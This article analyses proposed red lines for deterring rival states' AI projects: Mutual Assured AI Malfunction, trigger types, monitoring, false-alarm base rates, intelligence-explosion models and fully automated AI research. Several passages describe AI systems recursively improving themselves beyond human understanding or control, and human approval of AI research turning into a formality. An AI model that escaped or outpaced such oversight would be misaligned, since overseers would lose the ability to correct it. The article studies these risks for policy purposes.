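# Red lines for deterring a rival state's AI projects

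## Deterrence and the idea of a destabilizing AI project

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state warns another not to cross, threatening to respond if it does. Governments have drawn red lines around borders, missile deployments and nuclear weapons programmes. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that governments will or should draw them around the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On this view, a state that feared a rival's AI project would threaten to disable it by sabotage or, if necessary, by force, and the rival would hold back.

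A deterrent threat depends on a trigger, which is the observed event or measurement that the threatening state treats as crossing the line. Between nuclear powers, the clearest trigger is a missile launch, which early-warning systems can detect within minutes. An AI project has no trigger as clear, because it consists of data centres, software and researchers, and much of the same equipment runs ordinary commercial products.

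### Deterring, compelling and preventing

Most of the vocabulary of deterrence comes from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence is a threat that keeps an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat that makes an adversary do something, which can include stopping what it is already doing. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a guide for military readers, adds that a state can deter by threatening punishment, which would leave the adversary worse off for having acted, or denial, which would make the act fail.

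Deterrence and compellence differ mostly in who has to act, and when. A state that deters sets up a threat, such as a minefield, and waits, indefinitely if the threat works, while the adversary decides whether to advance. A state that compels usually has to start something itself and keep it up until the adversary gives way, so it needs a form of pressure that it can bear for that long. It also has to set a deadline, which Schelling noted must give the adversary enough time to comply but not so much that it has no need to. A demand to go back is also less clear than a demand to stop, because it leaves open how far back the adversary must go.

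Deterrence and compellence both require an assurance that the adversary won't be punished if it complies, because an adversary who expects to suffer either way has no reason to obey. A state that deters shows its good faith each day that the adversary holds back and goes unpunished, whereas a state that compels asks the adversary to trust in advance that a first concession won't bring a second demand. Biddle also points out that a deterred government can save face by claiming it never meant to act, while a compelled one gives way in public.

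She cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. A comparable figure for deterrence is hard to produce because outsiders can rarely tell whether a threat prevented an attack or nobody had planned one. The common belief that compellence is harder than deterrence therefore rests more on reasoning about incentives than on comparing success rates.

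The distinction between deterrence and compellence matters for AI because the work has already begun. A demand that a rival never start some future kind of AI research is deterrence. Schelling said that any attempt to stop a continuing activity has some of the character of compellence, and this applies to a demand that a rival halt a programme with staff, money and running data centres. He thought a demand for "none at all" could be simple when the activity was discrete, as with spy flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit. With subversion, even that demand was unclear, because the activity is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI development is closer to subversion than to fishing in this respect. A government ordered to stop would have to work out whether it must pause one training run, switch off its chips or delete its existing models.

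*Credible Commitments* uses the example of North Korea's nuclear programme. An outside power might try to deter Pyongyang from pursuing a programme or compel it to abandon one. In practice, threats work best for deterring and promises work best for compelling. By that reasoning, a state that wants a rival to shut down a running AI programme should expect to offer something in return.

How much a red line requires compellence rather than deterrence depends on where it is drawn. If it is well ahead of present work, the rival has nothing to undo. The room to draw such a line may be shrinking. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that the large role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of AI improving AI. If so, a broad demand against automated research would cover work that companies are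 already doing.

Strategists also distinguish pre-emptive from preventive action. A state acts pre-emptively when an attack looks imminent, and preventively when it uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Training an AI system is not an attack, so sabotaging the training is preventive, at least until the system is about to give its owner the means to strike. Setting the red line later in the rival's project makes the response look more like pre-emption, which governments find easier to justify, but leaves less time to respond.

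### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most of this debate concerns a proposal published in March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one.

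1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, so great powers will not sit by while one of them builds it.
2. Large AI projects are easy to disrupt and very hard to protect. Burying a data centre, for instance, could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.
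3. A state that plans a bid for dominance must therefore expect rivals to disable its project before completion.
4. Once states recognise this, they hold back, and the stalemate postpones superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff is already the default condition between AI powers, although it needs to be maintained. In their account, responses escalate from espionage through covert and then open sabotage to physical attack, which they think is probably unnecessary. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will give way to slow development under multilateral supervision, with the benefits shared through negotiation.

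MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because under MAD a state threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens mainly denial, before any attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, makes the same point. It calls MAIM preemption and compares it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, although the original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage".

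Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state threatened with denial has little reason to comply, because it loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or defies the threat and suffers sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would also have to spend heavily to harden its facilities, would reveal its intentions by doing so, and would face further escalation. Those are real disadvantages, but the objection still has force against a red line that covers a rival's whole programme. It has much less force against a narrow red line, which lets a state that complies keep nearly everything else. The choice of red line therefore determines how much a state loses by complying, as well as when the response comes.

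The paper's appendix denies that it advocates attacking other countries' AI facilities. The appendix says the paper analyses a dynamic that may soon exist between major powers, as people could discuss MAD during the Cold War without advocating nuclear war. That is fair as far as attacks go. But the paper also recommends that states improve their ability to disrupt rival projects by cyberattack and make their readiness to do so common knowledge, which goes beyond forecasting. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, associated with the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained of this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, finding it unclear whether MAIM was a claim about how the world will work or how it should work.

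### Dominance and loss of control

One of the two grounds Hendrycks and colleagues give for calling a project destabilizing is that it might succeed. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could speed up all its later military innovation. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the owner's will. For instance, AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

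In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning an AI race would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a related term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon also questions this, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

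A state's red lines depend on how large an advantage it means to prevent a rival from gaining. MAIM is aimed chiefly at preventing a strategic monopoly, but Hendrycks and colleagues also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which is a much lower threshold. A government that took this statement literally could treat a good deal of ordinary AI progress as a provocation.

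The other ground is that the project might fail. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. They think that a full-speed recursion with present safeguards would probably end in a loss of human control, and that the resulting system would endanger every country. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the responsible state's allies would have reason for grave concern.

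The fear of dominance and the fear of losing control of AI call for different red lines. A rival's powerful system is far less threatening to a state that has an equal one, so a red line against dominance would be based on the gap between the two sides, and perhaps on signs that the leader means to exploit it. A runaway system would be dangerous even if the state that built it were behind in the race, or if both sides had built it together. A red line against loss of control would therefore be based on how much the AI systems do without human supervision and how good the safeguards are.

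A government's fears also determine what would reassure it. Proof that a rival's project has excellent safeguards would calm a government that feared a runaway system, but it might alarm one that feared domination, since a state can use superintelligence as a weapon only if it can control it. Stealing the rival's model eases the fear of domination because it narrows the gap. For that reason, a commenter defending the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article counts such theft as arguably a kind of MAIM attack. But theft worsens the fear of losing control, because two states then hold the dangerous system instead of one.

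Fear of losing control also depends on how much risk a rival will accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They worry that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage. An outside government would have to infer that tolerance from something it can observe.

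Hendrycks and Khoja favor automated research as a red line largely because they consider it the most plausible path to AI dominance and also a plausible path to losing control of AI. A very large project that still relied on human researchers would raise only the fear of dominance, and a small, reckless one would raise only the fear of losing control.

### Would states see AI training as a reason to risk war?

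Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would act on either fear. A state would have to know with high confidence that a rival was about to dominate it using a technology nobody has seen, and it would have to accept the risk of war. They observe that governments now treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, governments would have to see a frontier training run or a large data centre as an act of war. The saboteur would also run a serious risk. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

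They contrast this with MAD, under which rivals tolerate one another's arsenals and respond only to a launch. They acknowledge in a footnote that for countries other than the officially recognised nuclear-weapon states, building a bomb is itself a fairly visible red line. That case is closer to MAIM because the red line is a project rather than an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities. MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and analysts in Washington, and presumably in Beijing, know what is at stake. They also answer the charge of aggression by arguing that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would make the threat to sabotage it self-defence.

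The example of mutual assured destruction (MAD) supports a red line against superintelligence less than it seems to. Norms about nuclear weapons changed after 1945, when everyone had seen what the bomb did, but this red line has to work before any such demonstration. The point about intelligence agencies is stronger. It gives reason to expect spying and quiet sabotage, but it doesn't show that a government would risk open war.

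The historical record on preventive attacks is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet worm did damage nuclear facilities in Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

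Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give reasons both for and against expecting a state to risk war over a rival's AI project. Policymakers who lack concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity". Yet the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a comparable gamble would be especially likely if the other side's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. On that account, a state's resolve depends heavily on what it can observe of its rival's progress.

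The Cuban missile crisis also shows how a red line can fail. The United States had threatened in advance to respond if the Soviets installed weapons on the island, but they did so anyway. Schelling judged that some part of the threat was apparently unclear or not credible. Kennedy then had to compel the Soviets to remove missiles that were already there, which was much riskier than deterring their installation. His aircraft could photograph the launch sites, but an AI project may not offer such visible evidence. A government that hopes to deter one would have to decide beforehand exactly what activity in a rival's laboratories or data centres would trigger its response.

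## Kinds of trigger and what makes one usable

Proposed red lines for AI differ mainly in what a government would have to observe before it responded. It could look at what goes into a rival's project, what the rival does with its AI systems, what those systems can do, what the rival wants from them, or how far ahead they are. Each could become a warning:

- Inputs: "We will respond if you put more than a stated number of advanced chips in one data centre."
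- Activities: "We will respond if AI systems start designing your next model without human researchers."
- Capabilities: "We will respond if you build a model that can shut down another country's power grid."
- Intent: "We will respond if you launch a project to gain sole control of superintelligence."
- Relative position: "We will respond if your best systems get more than a year ahead of ours."

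Hendrycks and colleagues mention all five kinds of trigger. They discuss chips and data centres, warn against an intelligence recursion, and object to bids for dominance and to a large disadvantage in capabilities. Their appendix also lists "critical capabilities", including expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

A red line on autonomous research can apply to either the capability or the activity. If a company owned a model that could do AI research unaided but used it only to write software for customers, the company would have crossed a red line against the capability but not one against the activity.

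Domestic laws suggest that prohibitions on uses of AI may be easier to write than prohibitions on capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the two. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, and about half name a way to detect violations. Only a fifth of the capability-based ones are binding, and two fifths name a detection method. This is weak evidence about how well one state could police another, because a rival government can't demand documents from companies the way their regulators can.

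### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on work by the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

1. The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
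2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It credibly has the capability to carry out its threat.
5. It credibly has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets several of these conditions, but he considers its main problem to be the lack of effective, clear and monitorable red lines. Without them, a state could be able and willing to sabotage a rival's project and still not know when to do it.

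He illustrates the conditions with Taiwan. The United States wants to prevent a large-scale Chinese attack, and the start of that attack is the red line, so China can't attack without crossing it. With AI, states fear a rival's dominance or a loss of human control, and it would be too late to respond once either had happened. They have to draw the red line at some earlier step, and a rival may find a way to reach the same outcome without taking that step.

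A limit on inputs is open to this kind of evasion. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that compute, chips and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress, because new algorithms, model architectures or more efficient learning from data could matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, and senior American officials said they were surprised. R1 shows that a developer can do more with less hardware, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could reach superintelligence without a great deal of hardware. A state could also steal a finished model and avoid the training run.

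Monitoring would be difficult even if the rival had no way around the red line. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Outsiders may also never get to use the most important systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release.

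Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it couldn't detect them until it had used the threat to get inspections. It could instead threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspections, but he thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail. The problem is less severe for large data centres, which a state can partly observe from outside. It could start with a red line there and bargain for inspections later.

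The rival also has to understand what the red line forbids. Hendrycks told Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary and keep changing. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject "AGI" as a threshold too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations, although they think governments can start with a somewhat ambiguous red line and clarify it through talks. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), openly provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to develop superintelligence. It argues that clarity about the incentives makes deterrence more effective, and that a written rule can also specify when such actions are acceptable.

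A forecaster told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A government could easily communicate a limit based on a test score, but a rival might reach that score harmlessly or do something dangerous without reaching it. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the actual worry but much harder to apply. One interviewee thought it might cover something as mundane as compiler optimisation, in which software automatically speeds up a program.

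### Warning time and harmless work

A red line that meets these conditions is still useless if it leaves no time to act. The warning margin is the time between the crossing and the outcome the red line is meant to prevent. In that time, the threatening state has to notice the crossing, check the evidence, decide on a response and carry it out. MAIM needs more time than a single strike would, because its responses are supposed to escalate in steps that give the rival a chance to back down.

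Suppose superintelligence would arrive nine months after a rival crossed the line. If intelligence agencies took three months to notice and the government took another two to confirm the report and decide, four months would remain for all the stages of escalation. If superintelligence would instead arrive after six weeks, it would be there before the agencies noticed the crossing. For this reason Abecassis objects to waiting until a rival deploys AI systems capable of an intelligence recursion, which he considers the latest possible moment to react.

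A trigger also has to exclude most harmless work. It can fail because the red line is too broad, as with a ban on all large data centres, or because apparent evidence of a violation has an innocent explanation. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and the United States mistaking this for a surge towards superintelligence. US officials then activate their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate.

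Even before anyone attacks, mistakes of this kind undermine the assurance that a rival will be left alone if it complies. They can also make the threat less credible, because the rival may doubt that any government would risk war over a cloud computing service.

### Early and late triggers

Choosing how early in an AI project to set a trigger involves a trade-off between these tests. The developer buys chips, installs them in data centres, trains a model, finds out what it can do and puts it to work. Outsiders can see the early, physical steps most easily, but the same chips could run a chatbot or a weather forecast. Once AI systems are designing their successors, there are fewer innocent explanations, but the evidence is mostly inside software and there may be little time left to respond.

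Abecassis would choose an early trigger, such as advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI in exchange for practical monitoring. Such a broad red line would also give a rival more reason to defy the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a later trigger, fully automated research. They accept that this may be too close to superintelligence. If it is, they think inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

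The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One said that setting them too early could handicap beneficial development, while setting them too late would make them useless. Another thought that developers might automate AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", so a ban would have blocked progress needlessly. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed thresholds. Reporting would give governments better evidence, but a state that relied on deterrence would still have to decide which reports to respond to.

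Intent and relative position can become visible at almost any stage. A government may announce its ambitions before buying any chips, or hide them until the end. A lead can also open up early, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a small lead in AI would compound into a much larger one. If so, a state that waited for a decisive gap might have very little time to close it, but one that responded to a small gap would be responding to normal competition.

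### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate trigger will produce mostly false alarms if destabilizing projects are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of suspect projects are truly destabilizing, and that a trigger catches 90 percent of those but also fires on 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 suspect projects, 50 are destabilizing and the trigger fires on 45 of them. It also fires on 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 140 alarms, only 45 are correct:

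(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.140 ≈ 32%

A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit a harmless project about two times in three and still miss five destabilizing ones. The result depends heavily on the share of suspect projects that are destabilizing. If that share were half instead of 5 percent, 90 percent of the alarms from the same trigger would be correct.

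A 32 percent chance is enough to justify a diplomatic inquiry or closer surveillance, but it is a poor basis for a missile strike. A frightened government might strike anyway. On a simple comparison of expected harms, attacking is worthwhile if missing a destabilizing project would be more than about 2.1 times as bad as attacking a harmless one (95 ÷ 45). Arnold thinks states would regard a miss as existential, so their ratio would be far higher. But the comparison assumes that the attack would work and that the government couldn't wait to learn more, and a wide warning margin gives it time to wait.

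Arnold recommends tracking many indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy as well as hardware. Whether this helps depends on how a government combines them. Suppose it adds a second indicator with the same error rates as the first, and the two make mistakes independently. If the government acts only when both raise an alarm, it will be right 81 percent of the times it acts, but it will miss about ten of the 50 destabilizing projects instead of five. If it acts when either raises an alarm, it will miss almost none, but it will be right only about 22 percent of the times it acts. Adding indicators therefore makes mistaken attacks more likely if any one of them is enough to justify an attack.

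Real indicators are unlikely to be fully independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. A large cloud computing project, for example, would increase both chip purchases and electricity use. If the second indicator fired on half of the harmless projects that had already set off the first, instead of a tenth, the two alarms together would be right only 46 percent of the time. One measure of hardware and one of how researchers work would probably be more informative than two measures of hardware.

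Jackson and colleagues describe one way to handle this, which is to use Bayesian networks to represent how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also warn that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for such models. This would be a severe problem here because nobody has a set of known destabilizing projects on which to test a trigger, so any government's error-rate estimates would be largely guesses.

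The ratings in the following table are judgements that assume the rival permits no inspections. A "good" rating for harmless activity means that the trigger catches little of it.

| Kind of trigger | Hard to avoid on the way to the outcome | Can be monitored | Can be communicated | Warning margin | Harmless activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Partial: frontier AI needs many chips, but better algorithms or theft can reduce the need | Good: large data centres are hard to hide, although their use is less visible | Good: a government can state a number | Good: developers need the hardware before they can build the system | Poor: ordinary commercial services use the same chips |
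| Activities | Partial: automated research is a likely route to superintelligence, but perhaps not the only one | Poor: the work happens in software inside ordinary data centres | Partial: full automation is a clear idea, but heavy assistance shades into it | Disputed: estimates run from days to years | Good for full automation, poor if the line also covers AI assistance |
| Capabilities | Good: dominance requires dangerous capabilities, although a list might omit the crucial one | Poor: even developers misjudge their models | Partial: test scores are clear but are weak proxies for danger | Partial: the model already exists, but its owner may not have used it | Partial: the same skills serve medicine, programming and defence |
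| Intent | Poor: a company could lose control of a system without seeking dominance | Partial: speeches are public, but plans may be secret or misleading | Partial: states can condemn a bid for monopoly but will disagree about what counts as one | Good if the owner reveals its aims early, otherwise poor | Partial: politicians often talk about winning without a matching project |
| Relative position | Partial: dominance requires a large lead, but losing control does not | Poor: a state must compare its own systems with a rival's unreleased ones | Poor: there is no agreed unit for a lead | Partial: a small lead may grow quickly | Poor: a lead can widen through ordinary progress, or because the other side slows down |

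## Fully automated AI research as a trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and colleagues define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. People usually pictured the older idea of recursive self-improvement as a single machine rewriting itself, rather than a population of AI systems designing its successors.

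In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, one AI does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human, and its developer makes 10,000 copies. In principle, the copies could do as much work as a million researchers working around the clock. In the example, this speeds up AI progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of development into a year.

A million AI copies may speed up research only tenfold, because many of them would have the same ideas, and an experiment that needs three weeks on a cluster of chips takes three weeks however fast the researcher thinks. If the developer used to employ 1,000 people, its research labour has grown a thousandfold, so a tenfold speed-up means that the pace of progress rose only with the cube root of labour (10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000). This assumption is cautious about what extra researchers achieve but less cautious about chips,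 because the copies have to run on hardware that the developer also needs for experiments.

A steady tenfold speed-up would be enough to alarm a rival. In six months, the automated project would make five years of ordinary progress while the rival made six months' worth, widening the gap between them by four and a half years. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a recursion could outpace rivals even if its improvements were not explosive.

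### When AI progress would speed itself up

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one arrive sooner, so a large, one-off speed-up is not enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, examine when an explosion would happen if AI systems improved only their software and the stock of chips stayed the same.

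Two things pull against each other. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. A simplified version of the model is:

growth rate of software = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of the software, E is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

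While humans do the research, E depends mostly on how many people a company hires. Once AI does all of it, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort from the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1, meaning that the returns to research outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas.

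Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes four months, and λ is 1.

- If β is 0.5, r is 2. The next four doublings take about 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1 months. The software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 11 months.
- If β is 1.5, r is about 0.67. The next four doublings take about 5.7, 8, 11.3 and 16 months. The same 32-fold improvement takes 45 months, and progress keeps slowing.

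Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. To estimate r, researchers have to separate past gains due to better software from those due to more chips, then assume that the pattern would continue once machines did the work. The model also leaves out some possible obstacles. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 11 participants named computing power as a possible limit on autonomous research and five named data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If AI systems could run experiments but couldn't tell which were worth running, human judgement would remain a bottleneck and E would not keep up with A.

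This uncertainty limits what a rival government could learn from a crossing. In both numerical cases, the developer hands its research over to AI on the first day, and the first doubling takes four months. The cases first differ in the second doubling, which takes just under three months in one and nearly six in the other. A government that responded at once might be stopping either an explosion or a programme that was about to slow down by itself.

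The condition also explains why Hendrycks and colleagues insist on *full* automation. As long as people have to do part of the work, their speed limits how fast the rest can go. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that once models can reliably judge their own answers, "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" will disappear.

### How much research AI already does

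Seventeen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed described a similar path to full automation. AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. The companies say they are now somewhere in the middle of that path.

Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, said that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set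 the research priorities.

Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research, whereas OpenAI's milestone concerns the length and type of task that a system can complete. Neither measures how much faster each company now improves its models, which is what a rival would most want to know. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it can attribute to AI.

That finding is consistent with the rapid rise in Claude's share. Suppose the steps of a research programme have to be done one after another, and AI does 26 percent of them instantly. The other 74 percent take people as long as before, so the programme runs only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To reach the tenfold speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work, and going from 90 to 95 percent would double the speed again. Real research isn't a single sequence of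 tasks, but the calculation shows why acceleration could stay modest for a long time and then rise steeply as the last human steps disappear.

For the same reason, a red line at a stated percentage would be risky. A rival at 80 percent might be moving five times as fast as before, and one at 95 percent 20 times as fast, so a small error in the estimate would matter a great deal near the top of the scale. The estimate would also come from the rival's own company, which could change its definition of "led" or stop publishing the figure.

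### The researchers' view

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven participants worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

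Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse by speeding everything up. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power in the hands of whoever automated research first.

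That last number is interesting because MAIM chiefly aims to prevent a strategic monopoly. These researchers worried more about people losing oversight of the technology than about one actor gaining a monopoly. A red line that addressed their worries would focus mostly on supervision, and it would apply to a state's own companies as much as to a rival's.

The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had written or thought about the subject, and only 14 percent of those they invited accepted. They tried to include dissenters and don't claim to have found a consensus. Academics were noticeably more sceptical than company researchers, who have seen more of the technology. But some participants pointed out that the companies also have a reason to exaggerate it.

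Participants agreed about the risk but were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties. Verification was a problem, as well as definition and timing. One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were obeying the rules. Others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule does not adapt to circumstances, but everyone can see what it is, and nobody has to trust the judgement of the person applying it.

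The study defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". The participants were therefore talking about regulation at least as much as threats between states. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to deterrence, because a regulator needs a rule it can enforce fairly against every company, year after year, whereas a state that threatens a rival needs to recognise one very dangerous project. Their objection about verification is stronger, since a foreign government can't send in inspectors without permission.

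One participant, a professor from China, said that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented". This is one person's impression from 2025. If Chinese officials also doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, Beijing would have little reason to make threats over an American recursion, but it might also think it would give up very little by promising not to attempt one itself.

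### Drafting the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would clearly be warranted if "a huge fleet of AIs" in a rival state were fully autonomously engineering the next generation of AI. A government could turn this into a one-sentence warning:

"We will respond if a large fleet of AI systems designs your next generation of AI fully autonomously."

The sentence works well for the extreme case, in which thousands of AI systems do everything with no human involved, but much less well for the cases a government is likely to meet first.

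*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May. The word "designs" is too vague to settle whether a company with a figure like that has crossed the red line. If people decided what to build and used AI only to write the code, the company is nowhere near the line. But much AI research consists of writing code to try out variations on a model and keeping the best. If AI writes that code and also picks the variations, it has begun to design the model. The percentage is the same in both situations. A better wording would specify the decisions that matter, such as which experiments to run, how to interpret them and what goes into the next model.

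Suppose that AI leads a quarter of a company's research projects under human supervision. Whether the company has crossed a red line against "fully automated AI research" depends on what "fully" applies to. If it applies to the company's whole research programme, the company is far from the line and could avoid ever crossing it by keeping a few token projects for humans. If it applies to any single project, the company might have crossed the line many times already, perhaps with projects as minor as speeding up a data-cleaning program. The government setting the line would have to specify the chain of work that leads to a new leading model, and ask whether people still make the main decisions anywhere in it.

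In another company, humans approve everything but understand little of what they approve. The AI systems are not acting "autonomously" in the ordinary sense, because each step needs a person's approval, but this may be almost as dangerous as having no people involved. Field and colleagues quote a statement with the same problem from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A company would fully comply with this rule even if its staff approved every request without understanding it.

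Human approval would probably soon become a formality at the scale of the MAIM paper's illustration, in which AIs do the work of a million researchers. If they produced one result for every month of human-equivalent work, there would be a million results a month to review. Each of 1,000 reviewers would have to check 50 every working day, with under ten minutes for each. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that preventing AI capabilities from outrunning the safeguards would require meaningful human inspection, which would greatly slow a recursion. The speed of a company's progress is therefore evidence of how closely people are supervising the research. If progress sped up tenfold and the research staff didn't grow, they could hardly be checking the work properly.

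The words "large fleet" exclude a small group that gives AI complete autonomy on a modest cluster, and in most cases they should. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that an AI system training a small model entirely by itself would be a useful sign of progress. A university might try this as an experiment, and no sensible government would threaten sabotage over it. But if the systems made their own software ten times as efficient, the same cluster could run ten times as many copies. A successful small project could therefore become a large fleet without buying more chips, and small projects are the hardest to detect from abroad.

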